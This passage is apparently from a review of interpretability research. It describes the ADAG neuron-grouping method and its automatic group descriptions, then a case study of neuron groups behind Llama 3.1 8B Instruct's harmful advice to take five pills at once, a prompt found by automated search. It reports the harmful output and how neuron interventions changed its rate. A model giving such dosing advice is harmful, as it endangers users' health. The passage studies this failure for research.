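Arora and colleagues, the team behind the neuron graphs, test labels more directly in their ADAG system. They first give each neuron two profiles. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. The preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers, which is a problem for the usual practice of looking at the words on which a neuron is most active.

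ADAG then groups neurons that have similar profiles. The similarity of two neurons on one prompt is

$$S = \frac{2\,s_{in}\,s_{out}}{s_{in} + s_{out}}$$

where $s_{in}$ and $s_{out}$ compare their input and output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.8 and an output similarity of 0.2 score only 0.32. If their effects on the output are opposed, they score 0, which helps to keep a neuron that supports a refusal apart from one that opposes it. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposed effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

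One language model proposes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's profiles from a description alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 would be a perfect match. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, a human expert and the program compared as follows:

| Description of | Human expert | ADAG |
|---|---|---|
| Which input words activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
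| Which next words the group promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the automatic descriptions are about as good as the expert's for inputs and much better for outputs. For the "say Austin" group, however, the expert's description of the inputs scored 0.665 and the program's only 0.437. The program also had an advantage because it could generate 20 descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. The comparison covers only one expert and one circuit, in which people already knew what to look for.

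### Neurons behind harmful medical advice

ADAG is the only one of these approaches with a detailed published case of misbehavior. In that case, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is given a prompt that researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, found by automated search. In the prompt, an impatient user complains about "ridiculous" advice and says there are five pills left over from breakfast but no time to check which one comes next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once.

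In the earlier study, about 150 variants of this prompt produced harmful advice at rates from 0% to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues drew a neuron graph for each variant at the last token before the answer and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Then, on the original prompt, they either switched a group off or doubled its activity at every position. For each change, they generated 50 answers and had another language model judge them. Without any change, 28% of answers were harmful.

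| Group, with its automatic label | Neurons | Harmful answers, switched off | Harmful answers, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two rows suggest that neurons responding to the word "pills" steer the model toward safe advice, while neurons responding to "ridiculous" steer it toward harmful advice. Across the variants, harmful answers were rarer when the "pills" group had more influence and more common when the "ridiculous" group did. An analyst might not have guessed that a complaint about earlier advice would matter so much.

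The other rows show that the labels don't reliably describe what a group does. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made the model less safe, but it removed all the harmful answers. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful answers instead of lowering it. Arora and colleagues think that the "urgent medication reminders" group handles following instructions in general.

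Some of the effects may also come from disrupting the model. With the "pills" group switched off, 21% of answers were incoherent, compared with 5% before. The published table has no results for randomly chosen groups of the same size, which would show how much any change that large affects the answers.

The experiment shows that researchers can use neuron graphs to find groups of neurons that strongly affect a misbehavior, without training a transcoder for the model. But Llama 3.1 8B is at least twice the size of the models in most open case studies, and earlier work had already produced automatic descriptions of its neurons. A researcher repeating the experiment on Gemma 2 2B or Qwen3 4B could use the same tracing method but would need new descriptions. Transcoder graphs of the same prompts would then show whether the "pills" and "ridiculous" groups have counterparts among the transcoder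 features or are part of the error nodes.
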